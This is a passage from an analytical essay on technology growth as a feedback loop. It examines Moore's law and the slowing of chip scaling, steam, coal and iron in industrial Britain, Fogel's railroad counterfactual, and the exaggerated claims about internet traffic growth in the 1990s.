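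Still, design was a real constraint. Mack reported in 2015 that factories could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a processor, but that few chips came close, largely because designers could not keep up. Without design software, memory would most likely still have become cheap, but processors would have been much simpler. Shape of Code agrees that transistors would have kept shrinking, since smaller chips cost less to make. But simpler processors would have been less useful, so fewer would have sold, leaving less money for new factories.

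### Competitors, roadmaps and failed alternatives

One generation of memory chips shows how the schedule could have slipped. In the late 1970s most American firms built new techniques into their 64-kilobit chips to get a head start on the following generation, and almost all of them ran into delays. In earlier years such delays would have held up the whole industry. This time Japanese firms took the safer course of upgrading their existing designs, and reached the market almost two years before the Americans. Japan's government had spent about $250 million on a joint research programme from 1976 to 1979, which helped its firms catch up. By 1983 Japanese firms held three quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

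The 64-kilobit chip therefore arrived on time partly because of a government programme and a cautious engineering choice, either of which could have gone differently. But after Japan's entry, strong firms in two countries were trying different methods, so one group's mistake was less likely to delay the whole industry.

From the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association also published a roadmap of the performance chipmakers would need from each material and machine, and by when. It later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Firms wanted a roadmap, the historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, because a change to one manufacturing step affects the steps before and after it, and different companies supply the equipment for each. Chipmakers had also left much of their long-range research to suppliers and universities.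 With a shared target, each organization could prepare for a chip generation several years away without knowing exactly what the others were doing. Lécuyer adds that Moore and his associates set up the roadmaps, and that Intel's skill in managing them helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

Nobody could tell from the roadmaps which technique would work. In 1975 Moore expected electron beams or X-rays to do the finer printing that future chips would need. Others in the industry expected printing with light to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, and some firms spent heavily on replacements. Engineers kept improving the light-based method, and it remained in use long after the mid-1980s. Its planned successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography, was due as early as 2004 but did not reach volume production until around 2019. In the meantime manufacturers printed the finest patterns in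 two passes, which took twice as long.

The doubling time lengthened at once when CCD memories failed, but the trend hardly changed when X-ray printing failed to replace printing with light, because the older method was still improving. A history that follows only the successful chips would leave out both failures and make the choices look much clearer than they were to the people making them.

### The research needed to hold the pace

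Keeping up the pace took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of their work, reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

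These figures give a rough value for the returns exponent, the p in dA/dt = cA^p. If density doubles every two years, it grows by about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year over the same period, so each 1% rise in density went with a fall of about 0.2% in productivity. The exponent p is therefore about 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, chip density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, and by then it would have been doubling about every eight years. Doubling every two years over the same period gives a rise of about 3 million-fold. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the true exponent is somewhat higher.

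Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating steady exponential growth as the normal state of affairs. It argues that needing more researchers for the next doubling of chip density should be no surprise, because chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s and the next doubling therefore added vastly more than one in 1970 had. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it does not dispute the estimate.

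Revenue from chip sales could pay for those extra researchers, because the chip market grew by about 15% a year while research effort had to grow by about 7%. The cost of a factory was a greater strain, since it grew by about 19% a year under Rock's law.

### What slowed, and when

Different versions of Moore's law ended at different times, starting with power scaling. In the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 100 nanometres, electrons began to leak through them even when they were switched off. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, so packing in more transistors and running them faster produced too much heat. Processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, levelled off in the mid-2000s. Mack notes that much of the later performance gain came from putting several processor cores on one chip.

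The fall in cost per transistor slowed next. In the decade to 2015, Mack writes, the cost of a given area of silicon rose by about 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25%. Transistors therefore became about 17% cheaper each year, compared with 25% if the cost of silicon had stayed flat. He suggested that people might later see 2015 as the year the cost per transistor stopped falling. Estimates of prices at foundries, which make chips for other companies, suggest that it stopped falling a few years later. The figures below, which Shape of Code takes from a report on AI chips, are for a chip with a fixed number of transistors.

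| Generation (nm) | Mass production | Price per chip | Change from previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2004 | $2,433 | |
| 65 | 2006 | $1,428 | −41% |
| 40 | 2009 | $713 | −50% |
| 28 | 2011 | $453 | −36% |
| 20 | 2014 | $399 | −12% |
| 16/12 | 2015 | $331 | −17% |
| 10 | 2017 | $274 | −15% to −20% |
| 7 | 2018 | $233 | −15% |
| 5 | 2020 | $238 | +2% |

Most of the slowdown came after the 28-nanometre generation, years before the price stopped falling. The figures in the last row are estimates for 2020, when 5-nanometre factories were new and customers were paying heavily for the equipment, so the 5-nanometre price may well have dropped below that of the older generation later.

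The dates also hide some of the slowdown. Generation names once matched the size of a real feature on the chip but are now little more than labels, so a new name every year or two does not mean that density doubled. Intel's 14-nanometre chips went on sale in 2014, and its next generation took about five years to reach volume production. TSMC, the largest foundry, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025 and advertises a density gain of about 15% over the previous one. Density is still rising, but by much less per generation than Moore's law required.

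Whether this counts as a stall depends on the measure. The industry had expected clock speed to keep rising, so clock speed stalled in the ordinary sense. People had warned for decades that density would stop improving, and most of those warnings were premature. Kelly reports that IBM scientists gave Moore's law ten more years in 1978 and another ten in 1988. Moore wrote in 1995 that he had no idea what would happen beyond 0.18 microns (180 nanometres), a size the industry soon passed. Anyone who now says the physics made the slowdown obvious has to explain why people who knew the physics kept getting the date wrong.

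### Whether the growth was inevitable

Mack argues that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable. He thinks it became a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies believed their competitors would keep to the schedule and invested to avoid falling behind. Mody similarly compares it to the laws of economics, which arise from human behaviour but feel to each person like facts of life. He also quotes the historian David Brock, who likens Moore's law to legislation that the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain. Moore and Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, came to describe it in similar terms.

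These arguments explain the pace of progress: why firms kept paying for a new generation of chips every two or three years, and what might have happened if they had stopped believing in that schedule. They don't show that chips would have failed to improve without a shared belief. They also explain the later decades better than the early ones. Moore doubted that anyone was planning a business around his forecast in 1975, and the first roadmap came in the 1990s, after more than thirty years of growth.

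Kelly argues against the view that belief in Moore's law was enough to produce the progress it predicted. Magnetic storage improved exponentially from 1956, long before anyone named a law for it, and Ray Kurzweil has traced similar growth in computing back to 1900. Kelly also asks why, if belief is enough, it had not produced the same progress in solar panels and batteries, whose makers would have profited just as much. He concludes that the regularity comes from the technology, especially from the advantages of making things small, and guesses that Soviet engineers in a world without Western competition would have achieved the same exponential progress, perhaps more slowly.

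Kelly writes that Moore's law is "inevitable in its progression" but that "its slope is not", and his examples support the claim about slope. Moore told him that the industry once moved from a new generation every three years to one every two in order to get ahead of competitors. IBM improved the density of its disk drives by about 25% a year for 35 years while it controlled the patents, then aimed for 60% once rivals appeared. Kelly can therefore be right that chips would have kept improving sooner or later, and Mack and Mody can also be right that chips did not have to improve at the pace they did.

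Kelly's comparison with solar panels is out of date. Around 2009, he used solar panels and batteries as examples of technologies that were not improving exponentially. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (2023), Paul van Gerven lists both among the technologies whose steady cost declines suggest that Moore's law was in some way inevitable. The two technologies were used as evidence for inevitability both when they were improving slowly and when they were improving quickly. Kelly also searched for examples of exponential growth, and acknowledges that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady, so his examples are subject to survivorship bias.

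Walden Rhines, then head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, makes a more precise argument in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*. He treats Moore's law as a special case of the learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, a constant learning rate makes cost fall exponentially over time, even if nobody believes in Moore's law. If cost fell 30% a year and cumulative output grew 64% a year, the learning rate would be about 39%.

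But output grew that fast largely because costs were falling. The curve relates cost to output without explaining why demand kept growing. If demand had stopped growing, production would have taken longer to double and costs would have fallen more slowly. Rhines accepts that the annual decline in costs slows as cumulative output becomes very large. His argument therefore supports continued improvement for as long as demand grows, but gives little reason to expect any particular pace.

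Rhines goes further, writing that the reduction happens however engineers achieve it, and that "we inevitably do since we always have". Taken literally, this is retrospective determinism. The long record behind the claim also depends on counting memory bits as switches. They went from half of the total to 99.6% over twenty years, so rapid progress in memory could keep the combined curve falling while processors slowed. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) states that the law cannot end because its definition is fluid, but in that case the law's survival is not evidence of how long growth lasts.

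Neither side has much evidence on whether chips had to appear and take off when they did. Kilby and Noyce filed separate patents, which suggests that removing either inventor would have caused little delay. But the industry's early customers were the American military and space programmes, and without them the first factories might have come later.

Political conditions also favored chip progress. *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that in sixty years nobody seriously tried to stop it, governments subsidized the research, and no major war struck the countries most important to it. Chip progress continued through technical failures and changes in which firms and countries led, but it is much harder to learn from this record how it would have fared under a hostile government or during a war in Taiwan.

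## The Industrial Revolution: coal, steam and iron in Britain

Popular histories of the Industrial Revolution often describe a feedback loop between coal, steam and iron. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners dig deeper and kept coal cheap. Cheap coal lowered the cost of iron, and better ironwork improved the engines. Railways then ran on steam, carried coal and used large amounts of iron. All of these links existed, but the railways came more than a century after the first mine pumps, and for most of that time steam had very little effect on the British economy as a whole.

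### How long each link took

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful mine-pumping engine in 1712. His engines burned so much coal that they were rarely profitable far from a coal mine. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769, but it used steam at low pressure, and engineers later found that high pressure saved far more fuel. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in the early nineteenth century at Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive. High-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until the early 1840s, when a better boiler became available. Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that supplying one horsepower for an hour took about 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine, 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds early in the twentieth.

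Crafts also compiles estimates of how much power Britain used and what steam power cost. The costs are not adjusted for inflation and, after 1760, are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, such as Manchester.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
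| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam power doubled about every 13 or 14 years over this period, but it did not catch up with water power until 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine. From 1800 to 1830, steam horsepower more than quadrupled, although the cost of steam power to a mill did not fall. Engines in Cornwall improved in those years, but cheaper steam can't explain most of the growth. Mills and mines were expanding for other reasons and bought more engines as they grew.

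The iron industry also changed slowly. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1709, but most ironmasters kept using charcoal for another forty years or more. They began looking for a way to make wrought iron with mineral fuel in the 1730s and took half a century to find a good one. One link between iron and steam developed quickly. In the mid-1770s, John Wilkinson's new machine for boring cannon made cylinders accurate enough for Watt's new engine, and Wilkinson soon bought an engine to blow air into a furnace. According to Jack Goldstone's *Thoughts On The Industrial Revolution*, British pig iron output rose from 250,000 tons in 1800 to 750,000 in 1830 and more than 2 million by about 1850.

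Estimates of coal output before the 1850s, when the government began collecting figures, are rough. Historians usually put it at about 3 million tons in 1700, 15 million in 1800 and 30 million in 1830. Steam engines burned little of this. If the engines of 1800, with 35,000 horsepower in total, ran 4,000 hours a year at Watt's level of efficiency, they used about 0.8 million tons, or 5% of output. If every engine was as wasteful as Newcomen's, the share was about 12%. Homes and older industries burned most of the rest. Engines mattered more to the coal industry for the water they pumped than for the coal they burned, because many deep mines would have flooded without them.

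### How little steam added before 1830

Crafts estimated how much steam raised British output per worker, using the method economists apply to computers. Part of the gain came from giving each worker more power. From 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth in output per worker a year.

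The other part came from cheaper power. A horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices. At the 1870 rate, the power Britain used near the end of the period would have cost another £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Economists call this a social saving, the extra amount society would have had to pay to do the same things without the improvement. Spread over forty years, it comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

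Counting both railways and stationary engines, Crafts finds that steam added 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. Over those last thirty years, steam made British workers only about 0.6% more productive. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, with railways supplying most of both, then fell to 0.21 from 1870 to 1910. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

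Information technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year in the United States even between 1974 and 1990, well before its contribution peaked. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law. The price of a steam horsepower halved about every 49 years, based on the costs in the table.

Goldstone objects that this kind of accounting leaves out what new industries did for the rest of the economy. Iron output tripled from 1800 to 1830 while the price of bar iron fell by 60%, so the value of the iron rose by only 20%, but every trade that used metal tools or parts could buy much more iron for its money. This is a good argument against judging an industry by its sales. However, a social saving includes most of that benefit, since the iron of 1830 would have cost two and a half times as much at the 1800 price.

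The method is weaker at measuring uses nobody would have thought of at the old price, and effects on population. Goldstone argues that jobs in the new industries let people marry earlier, so the technology would have caused some of Britain's population growth. Crafts thinks such side effects of steam were negligible before 1850. The main textile machines had originally run on other power, and Birmingham and Manchester had grown up around canals. Even if steam's true contribution to growth before 1830 was five times Crafts's estimate, it would be only 0.1 percentage points a year, in an economy growing by 1.7% a year.

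### What people at the time expected

The best-known economists of the period did not foresee lasting growth. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Watt's first commercial engines started work. Smith knew that British manufacturers clustered near coal, but he expected any country to eventually reach the limit of wealth that its soil, climate and location allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low.

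Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population, if nothing checked it, would double every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by a fixed amount in each such period. After a century, Britain would have food for five times its original population, but unchecked growth would have multiplied the population by sixteen. Malthus expected hunger, disease or later marriage to hold the population below that level and keep most people poor. Britain's population grew about three-and-a-half-fold between 1801 and 1901, with the help of imported food, but its people became much richer.

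In 1817, David Ricardo argued that profits would fall as population grew. Farmers would have to use worse land, food would become more expensive, and employers would have to pay higher wages out of their profits, until nobody had much reason to invest. He thought machinery and better farming could repeatedly delay this, and that even the richest country in Europe was still far from the limit.

These expectations look foolish only in hindsight. Goldstone points out that in 1750, England and France had about as many people as five hundred years earlier, and that real wages in most of Europe were no higher. A forecaster in 1776 who used those five centuries as a reference class would have predicted spells of growth with no lasting gain. Even in 1817, steam had hardly affected the economy, and Ricardo would have struggled to justify a confident forecast of the next century from anything he could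 measure.

William Stanley Jevons had much better evidence when he published *The Coal Question* in 1865. He saw the feedback loop clearly and worried about how it would end. He reported that Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, and that their total coal use had then risen tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Efficiency made iron cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that coal use went up.

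British coal output was growing by about 3.5% a year. Jevons calculated that at that rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961, which was impossible. He concluded that coal would become more expensive and that this would noticeably hold back Britain's progress within a century.

British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, whereas growth of 3.5% a year would have brought it to about 500 million by then. Jevons was therefore right that the growth would end within a century. But he had dismissed petroleum as a substitute, and the British economy kept growing after coal declined. A historian could present Jevons as a prophet or an alarmist, depending on whether the subject is coal or living standards.

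### Whether Britain had to be first

Many historians have tried to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England rather than France. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, the draft of a well-known 1977 article, Crafts (1975) argues that the question can't be answered, because historians have many possible causes but only one event. A feature of English life may seem helpful only because England came first, and could even have been a handicap. Crafts compares the problem to a football match in which Walsall beat a much stronger Arsenal team 2–0, which did not prove that Walsall was the better team.

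Figures that Crafts takes from the economist W. W. Rostow show that the French and British economies were similar before the Industrial Revolution, which makes the argument matter more. Between 1700 and 1780, total production rose by 69% in France and 67% in Britain, and income per head by 27% and 29%. In 1780 France used more cotton and made more than twice as much iron, though it had nearly three times as many people. French inventors also came close to inventing the spinning jenny, one of the machines that launched the cotton industry, at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Such figures are rough, and a list of near-misses can make an alternative look likelier than it was, as in Tetlock and Lebow's experiments.

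Suppose that from 1700 England had a 2% chance each year of making the decisive inventions, and France had a 3% chance. An industrial revolution within a century would be almost certain, with a probability of over 99%, and England would still come first about 40% of the time despite its lower odds. An early success can also make the next one easier, so England could have been well ahead by 1790 without having had an advantage in 1740.

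Crafts goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about the odds beforehand from the fact that England industrialized first. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that England's yearly chance of industrializing was twice France's or half of it. Learning that England was first should then raise the probability of the first possibility from 50% to 67%. This is evidence, but much too weak to justify the confidence of most explanations. The historian David Landes replied in 1994 that so large a change needed large causes. But Crafts doesn't deny that large causes made industrialization likely, only that they must have favoured England over France.

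The economic historian Robert Allen stresses that British wages were high and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to develop machines that replaced workers and burned fuel. He estimates that the annual return on buying a spinning jenny was about 38% in England, 2.5% in France and negative in India. Newcomen's engine, which used 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, was worth using mainly at coal mines. Once British engineers had reduced the fuel it needed, other countries could use steam too. Allen's argument implies that if Britain had had low wages or expensive coal, the early machines would not have been worth perfecting and industrialization would have come much later. He wrote that the only route to the twentieth century ran through northern Britain.

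Allen's argument is strongest for the steam engine, because engineers could test and improve a terrible engine for decades only where somebody wanted to use it. It is weaker for spinning, because Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later found that hand spinners' wages were low and had not risen much before the machines arrived. In his draft, Crafts also mentions a theoretical objection to earlier versions of the argument. A firm that already uses the cheapest mix of labour and materials gains as much from saving a pound on materials as from saving a pound on wages, so high wages alone need not push inventors towards replacing workers.

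Joel Mokyr gives more weight to useful knowledge. In the eighteenth century, scientists, engineers and craftsmen in Europe increasingly shared what they knew and tried to apply it to production. Without this, Britain might still have had a burst of inventions, but the improvements would have run out, as they had after earlier bursts. Because many countries shared the knowledge, another part of western Europe would probably have industrialized somewhat later without Britain.

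Goldstone calls this close to circular, since historians decide which knowledge was useful by looking at what the Industrial Revolution used. China learned a great deal about crops, silk and ceramics after 1700 without industrializing. Goldstone thinks the knowledge that mattered was experimental mechanics and chemistry, along with craftsmen who could apply it, and finds that combination only in Britain. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, similarly uses Newcomen's engine to argue that the Industrial Revolution could not have happened without the Scientific Revolution. The engine worked because atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into a partial vacuum, and Europeans had learned about both in the seventeenth century. This is good evidence about Newcomen's engine, but many early cotton machines needed no such science.

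In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compares Britain with the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, and finds similar living standards until quite late in the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain relieved these shortages with coal and with imports from the Americas, where enslaved people grew the cotton and sugar. Replacing Britain's coal with firewood would have taken about 15 million acres of woodland by 1815, nearly half the area of England. Without coal and colonies, Britain would have needed ever more labour to supply itself from its own land, as the Yangzi delta did. *Teleology, Discontinuity and World History* (Pomeranz, 2013) treats modernity as the product of long-running processes across several regions, which happened to come together first in Europe.

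Crafts estimates that steam added very little to Britain's growth before 1830, so cheap coal for engines can't explain much of that growth. Spinning began with muscle and water power, which France also had. Coal is a much better explanation of why growth continued and sped up after 1830, when other countries might have run short of cheap power. France could plausibly have started first, but it is less clear that it could have kept up the same pace.

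### Earlier growth that faded

Other economies had grown for long periods before Britain's did. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, uses the word "efflorescence" for a period in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advance without leading to an industrial society. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China.

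The iron industry of Song China is the closest parallel to Britain's. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that it produced about 125,000 tons in 1078, twice Britain's output in 1780 by Rostow's figures. Ironworkers in the north had begun to use coal, and the capital, Kaifeng, was a huge market. Invaders captured Kaifeng in 1127, and the northern industry seems to have shrunk. But Hartwell inferred his total from tax records, and other scholars dispute it. The evidence doesn't show whether coal and iron in China were reinforcing each other or both growing because the state and the capital needed more.

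In the Netherlands, peat provided cheap fuel, and wind-powered sawmills lowered the cost of ships. The ships brought in timber and grain, and trade paid for more ships. Goldstone puts Dutch economic growth between 1630 and 1730 at no more than 1% a year, including population growth. Qing China tripled its population between 1620 and 1820 with no fall in living standards, which implies growth of about 0.56% a year. Britain grew faster, at 1.7% a year between 1780 and 1831, but this is only 0.7 points above the upper limit for the Dutch, and estimates for economies without national accounts could easily be wrong by a few tenths of a point.

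These cases resemble stalled feedback loops, but "stalled" is a stretch because there are no forecasts showing that people had expected the growth to continue. Hindsight can also make failure look inevitable. Someone who knows that Song iron declined can easily conclude that it lacked some essential ingredient, when it might have needed only a better-defended capital. Jones leaves more room for that possibility in *Growth Recurring*, where he argues that tendencies towards growth existed almost everywhere but something usually suppressed them. He gives political greed much of the blame.

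Goldstone thinks the British combination of fossil-fuel engines, experimental science and skilled craftsmen was unlikely to appear elsewhere. He may be right, but he identified the combination by looking at the one country where growth had continued. Jones's view suggests more possible starting points, and more ways for each to fail. The surviving records are too patchy to choose between the two views, or to calculate what share of early growth spurts faded.

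### American railroads and Fogel's counterfactual

Rostow used "take-off" to mean the start of lasting economic growth, and he called the railroad "historically the most powerful single initiator of take-offs". Many American historians agreed that the United States could not have grown as it did without railroads. Robert Fogel's *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) tested a narrower claim, that the country needed long-distance railroads to move food from the Midwest to the East and South. His 1964 book covered more of the railroads' effects.

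In the early 1850s, American boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Fogel showed that such a shift might benefit the country very little. If a merchant makes nine cents on a bushel of wheat and rail transport saves two, profit rises by 22%, so every merchant has a strong reason to switch. But moving all the wheat from boats to trains would save the country only $3.3 million.

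People can also misjudge when a new technology began to displace an older one. Pomeranz notes that railroads created work for horses, which had to carry the extra goods to and from the station. Between 1870 and 1900, the population of ten large American cities doubled, while the number of drivers of horse-drawn wagons more than quadrupled.

Fogel's social saving was how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods between the same cities without railroads. If wagons had been the only alternative, moving 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn 900 miles at an extra 25 cents per ton-mile would have added about $2.9 billion. With meat and other costs included, the total would have been around $4 billion, more than a third of national output.

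All the main grain markets of the Midwest were on navigable water. Shipping wheat from Chicago to New York by water cost about a quarter as much per ton-mile as by rail. Boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and could not run for about five months of the year, so Fogel added these costs to the published rates. He chose 1890 because railroads were then at their most efficient relative to boats, which should make the saving from railroads large.

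Fogel's answer was still only 0.6% of national output, according to Lance Davis's review of the 1964 book. Fogel separately estimated the figure for shorter journeys, such as those from farms to the main markets, at between 2.1% and 2.8%, or 1.0% to 1.2% if Americans had built more canals and better roads. Davis gives the book's main conclusion as a three-month delay, with income per person reaching its January 1890 level by the end of March. That roughly fits the 0.6% if income per person was growing by 2% a year. Including the shorter journeys would make the delay closer to ten or eleven months.

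Fogel also examined the supposed loop between railroads and industry. From 1840 to 1860, railroads accounted for 17% of the growth in iron output, less than 5% of the growth in coal and less than 3% of the change in manufacturing as a whole. Douglass North had reached a similar conclusion about iron. In 1860, making stoves added as much value as making iron rails.

Some weaknesses in Fogel's method make railroads look more important than they were. It assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price, although farmers could have moved and cities could have bought food nearby. *Social Savings* (Leunig 2010) shows that if demand is inversely proportional to price and the price halves, the gain to consumers is 69% of the social saving. If the price falls to a tenth, the gain is only 26%.

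Other weaknesses could have the opposite effect. Fogel assumed that boats could have carried much more freight without charging more, but he recognized that the Erie Canal might not have had room for it. Davis also points out that Fogel never solved the mathematical model meant to find the cheapest routes and instead assumed its solution.

The largest disagreement is over how cheap transport affected the rest of the economy. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, summarizes a newer study that puts the loss without railroads at 24.8% of GDP in 1890. Doubling a county's access to railroads raised its manufacturing productivity by 43.2%. Fogel assumed that the rest of the economy was already using its resources efficiently, so he counted only the extra cost of transport as a loss. If many factories were too small to be efficient, and railroads let them expand, the loss would be much greater.

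Fogel's result therefore depends heavily on that assumption, and 2% is probably too low. But even a loss of 24.8% is only about seven years of growth at 4% a year, roughly the American rate at the time. Both calculations compare the economy of 1890 with and without railroads, so they don't measure whether growth would also have been slower after 1890, which would matter more in the long run if railroads were part of a strong feedback loop.

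## The growth of the internet

The internet had about 1.8 million connected computers in July 1993 and 19.5 million four years later, according to *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues. Growth helped cause more growth. Each new user gave the others one more person to write to. A larger audience gave companies a reason to open websites, the websites attracted more users, and investors paid for faster lines, hoping to serve them all. Cheaper chips also lowered the price of computers, so more people could afford to join.

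Margherio and colleagues wrote that people had adopted the internet faster than any earlier technology. It reached 50 million users in four years, compared with 38 years for radio and 13 for television. But the 38 years run from when radio first existed, and the four years only from when the internet opened to the general public. ARPANET, the American military research network that grew into the internet, started running in 1969, 27 or 28 years before the internet reached 50 million people.

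### How much a larger network is worth

According to Metcalfe's law, the value of a communications network rises with the square of its number of users. Each of n users can contact n − 1 others, which makes about n² possible connections, while the network's cost rises roughly in proportion to n. Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, a system for connecting computers within a building, first put the argument on a slide around 1980. He recalls in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking* that he meant it to persuade customers to try networks large enough to be worth their cost. The writer George Gilder named it a law in 1993.

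Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's law is wrong*, objected that the n² formula treats every connection as equally valuable. Most people care about a few contacts and never use the rest. Suppose a user's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total value to that user then grows like log n, and the network's value grows like n log n.

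If a network grows from 1 million to 10 million users, its value rises 100-fold under Metcalfe's law. If value is instead proportional to n log n, it rises about 12-fold, because the number of users grows tenfold and the logarithm goes from 6 to 7. The value to each user rises tenfold under Metcalfe's law but only 17% under n log n.

The two formulas also imply very different feedback loops. Suppose a network's percentage growth rate is proportional to its value to each user. Under Metcalfe's law, the returns exponent is then 2, so growth is hyperbolic. Under n log n, growth is slightly faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. Between July 1993 and July 1997 the number of connected computers rose 11-fold, so the growth rate should have risen 11-fold under the first formula and by about 17% under the second. The number actually grew by 81%, 107%, 94% and 52% in successive years.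 It is hard to see an accelerating loop in those figures, though they don't settle how much a network is worth, since the keenest users tend to join first.

Metcalfe's law still has defenders. *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang et al., 2015) uses company revenue as its measure of value. This is a weakness, because revenue per user can also rise when a company gets better at selling advertisements.

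Converge Digest (2006) quotes Briscoe and colleagues blaming n² optimism for much of the gap between dot-com share prices and the real value of the internet. It is hard to know how many investors reasoned that way. A simpler mistake about how fast traffic was growing probably did more damage.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that carry traffic between cities. In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a paper that quoted an estimate by UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Margherio and colleagues repeated the figure in April 1998, attributing it to UUNet on page 8 but stating it as fact in their introduction. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". In a 2002 Wall Street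 Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in reports by the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission.

O'Dell may have been talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network rather than the internet's traffic. Odlyzko (2010) explained on a network operators' mailing list that this was what O'Dell and another executive, John Sidgmore, usually meant, and that UUNet's network was gaining market share. At a conference in 1998, an engineer asked Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. Another message in the discussion, *off-topic*, cites an email from the end of 2000 in which O'Dell described traffic as doubling each year and capacity as growing eightfold. Yet in September 2000, UUNet's chief operating officer had told the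 Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, had already published a much lower figure. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put traffic growth at about 100% a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) later extended their estimates of traffic on US backbones.

| December | Terabytes per month | Average yearly growth since the row above, using midpoints |
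|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.1-fold |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 1.9-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6-fold |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1-fold |

Traffic doubled every year until 1994, then grew 92-fold in two years, or about a doubling every 112 days. The famous claim that it doubled every 100 days was therefore nearly right for 1995 and 1996. Dreazen attributes the faster growth to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned a network for academics into a consumer service. But by the time Inktomi published its paper, growth was already returning to about a doubling a year.

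Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year. Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" loosely, for anything from 70% to 150% growth a year, or 5-fold to 16-fold over three years. If the 100-day rate had lasted from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000, US traffic would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month, at least a thousand times their estimate.

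*Internet growth* by Odlyzko checks the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, using simple arithmetic that anyone could have done. If traffic had doubled at that rate from the end of 1994, then by the end of 2000 each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

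Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, later wrote that it became clear only after the bubble burst that the claim of 12-fold annual growth was false, but Coffman and Odlyzko's 1998 article shows that this was clear earlier. Most internet companies kept their traffic figures private, so Coffman and Odlyzko relied partly on circumstantial evidence. One consulting firm was still estimating growth of 200% a year in about 2001. A careful investor could have been unsure whether traffic was doubling or tripling each year, but had little reason to believe it was growing 12-fold.

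### What telecom companies built

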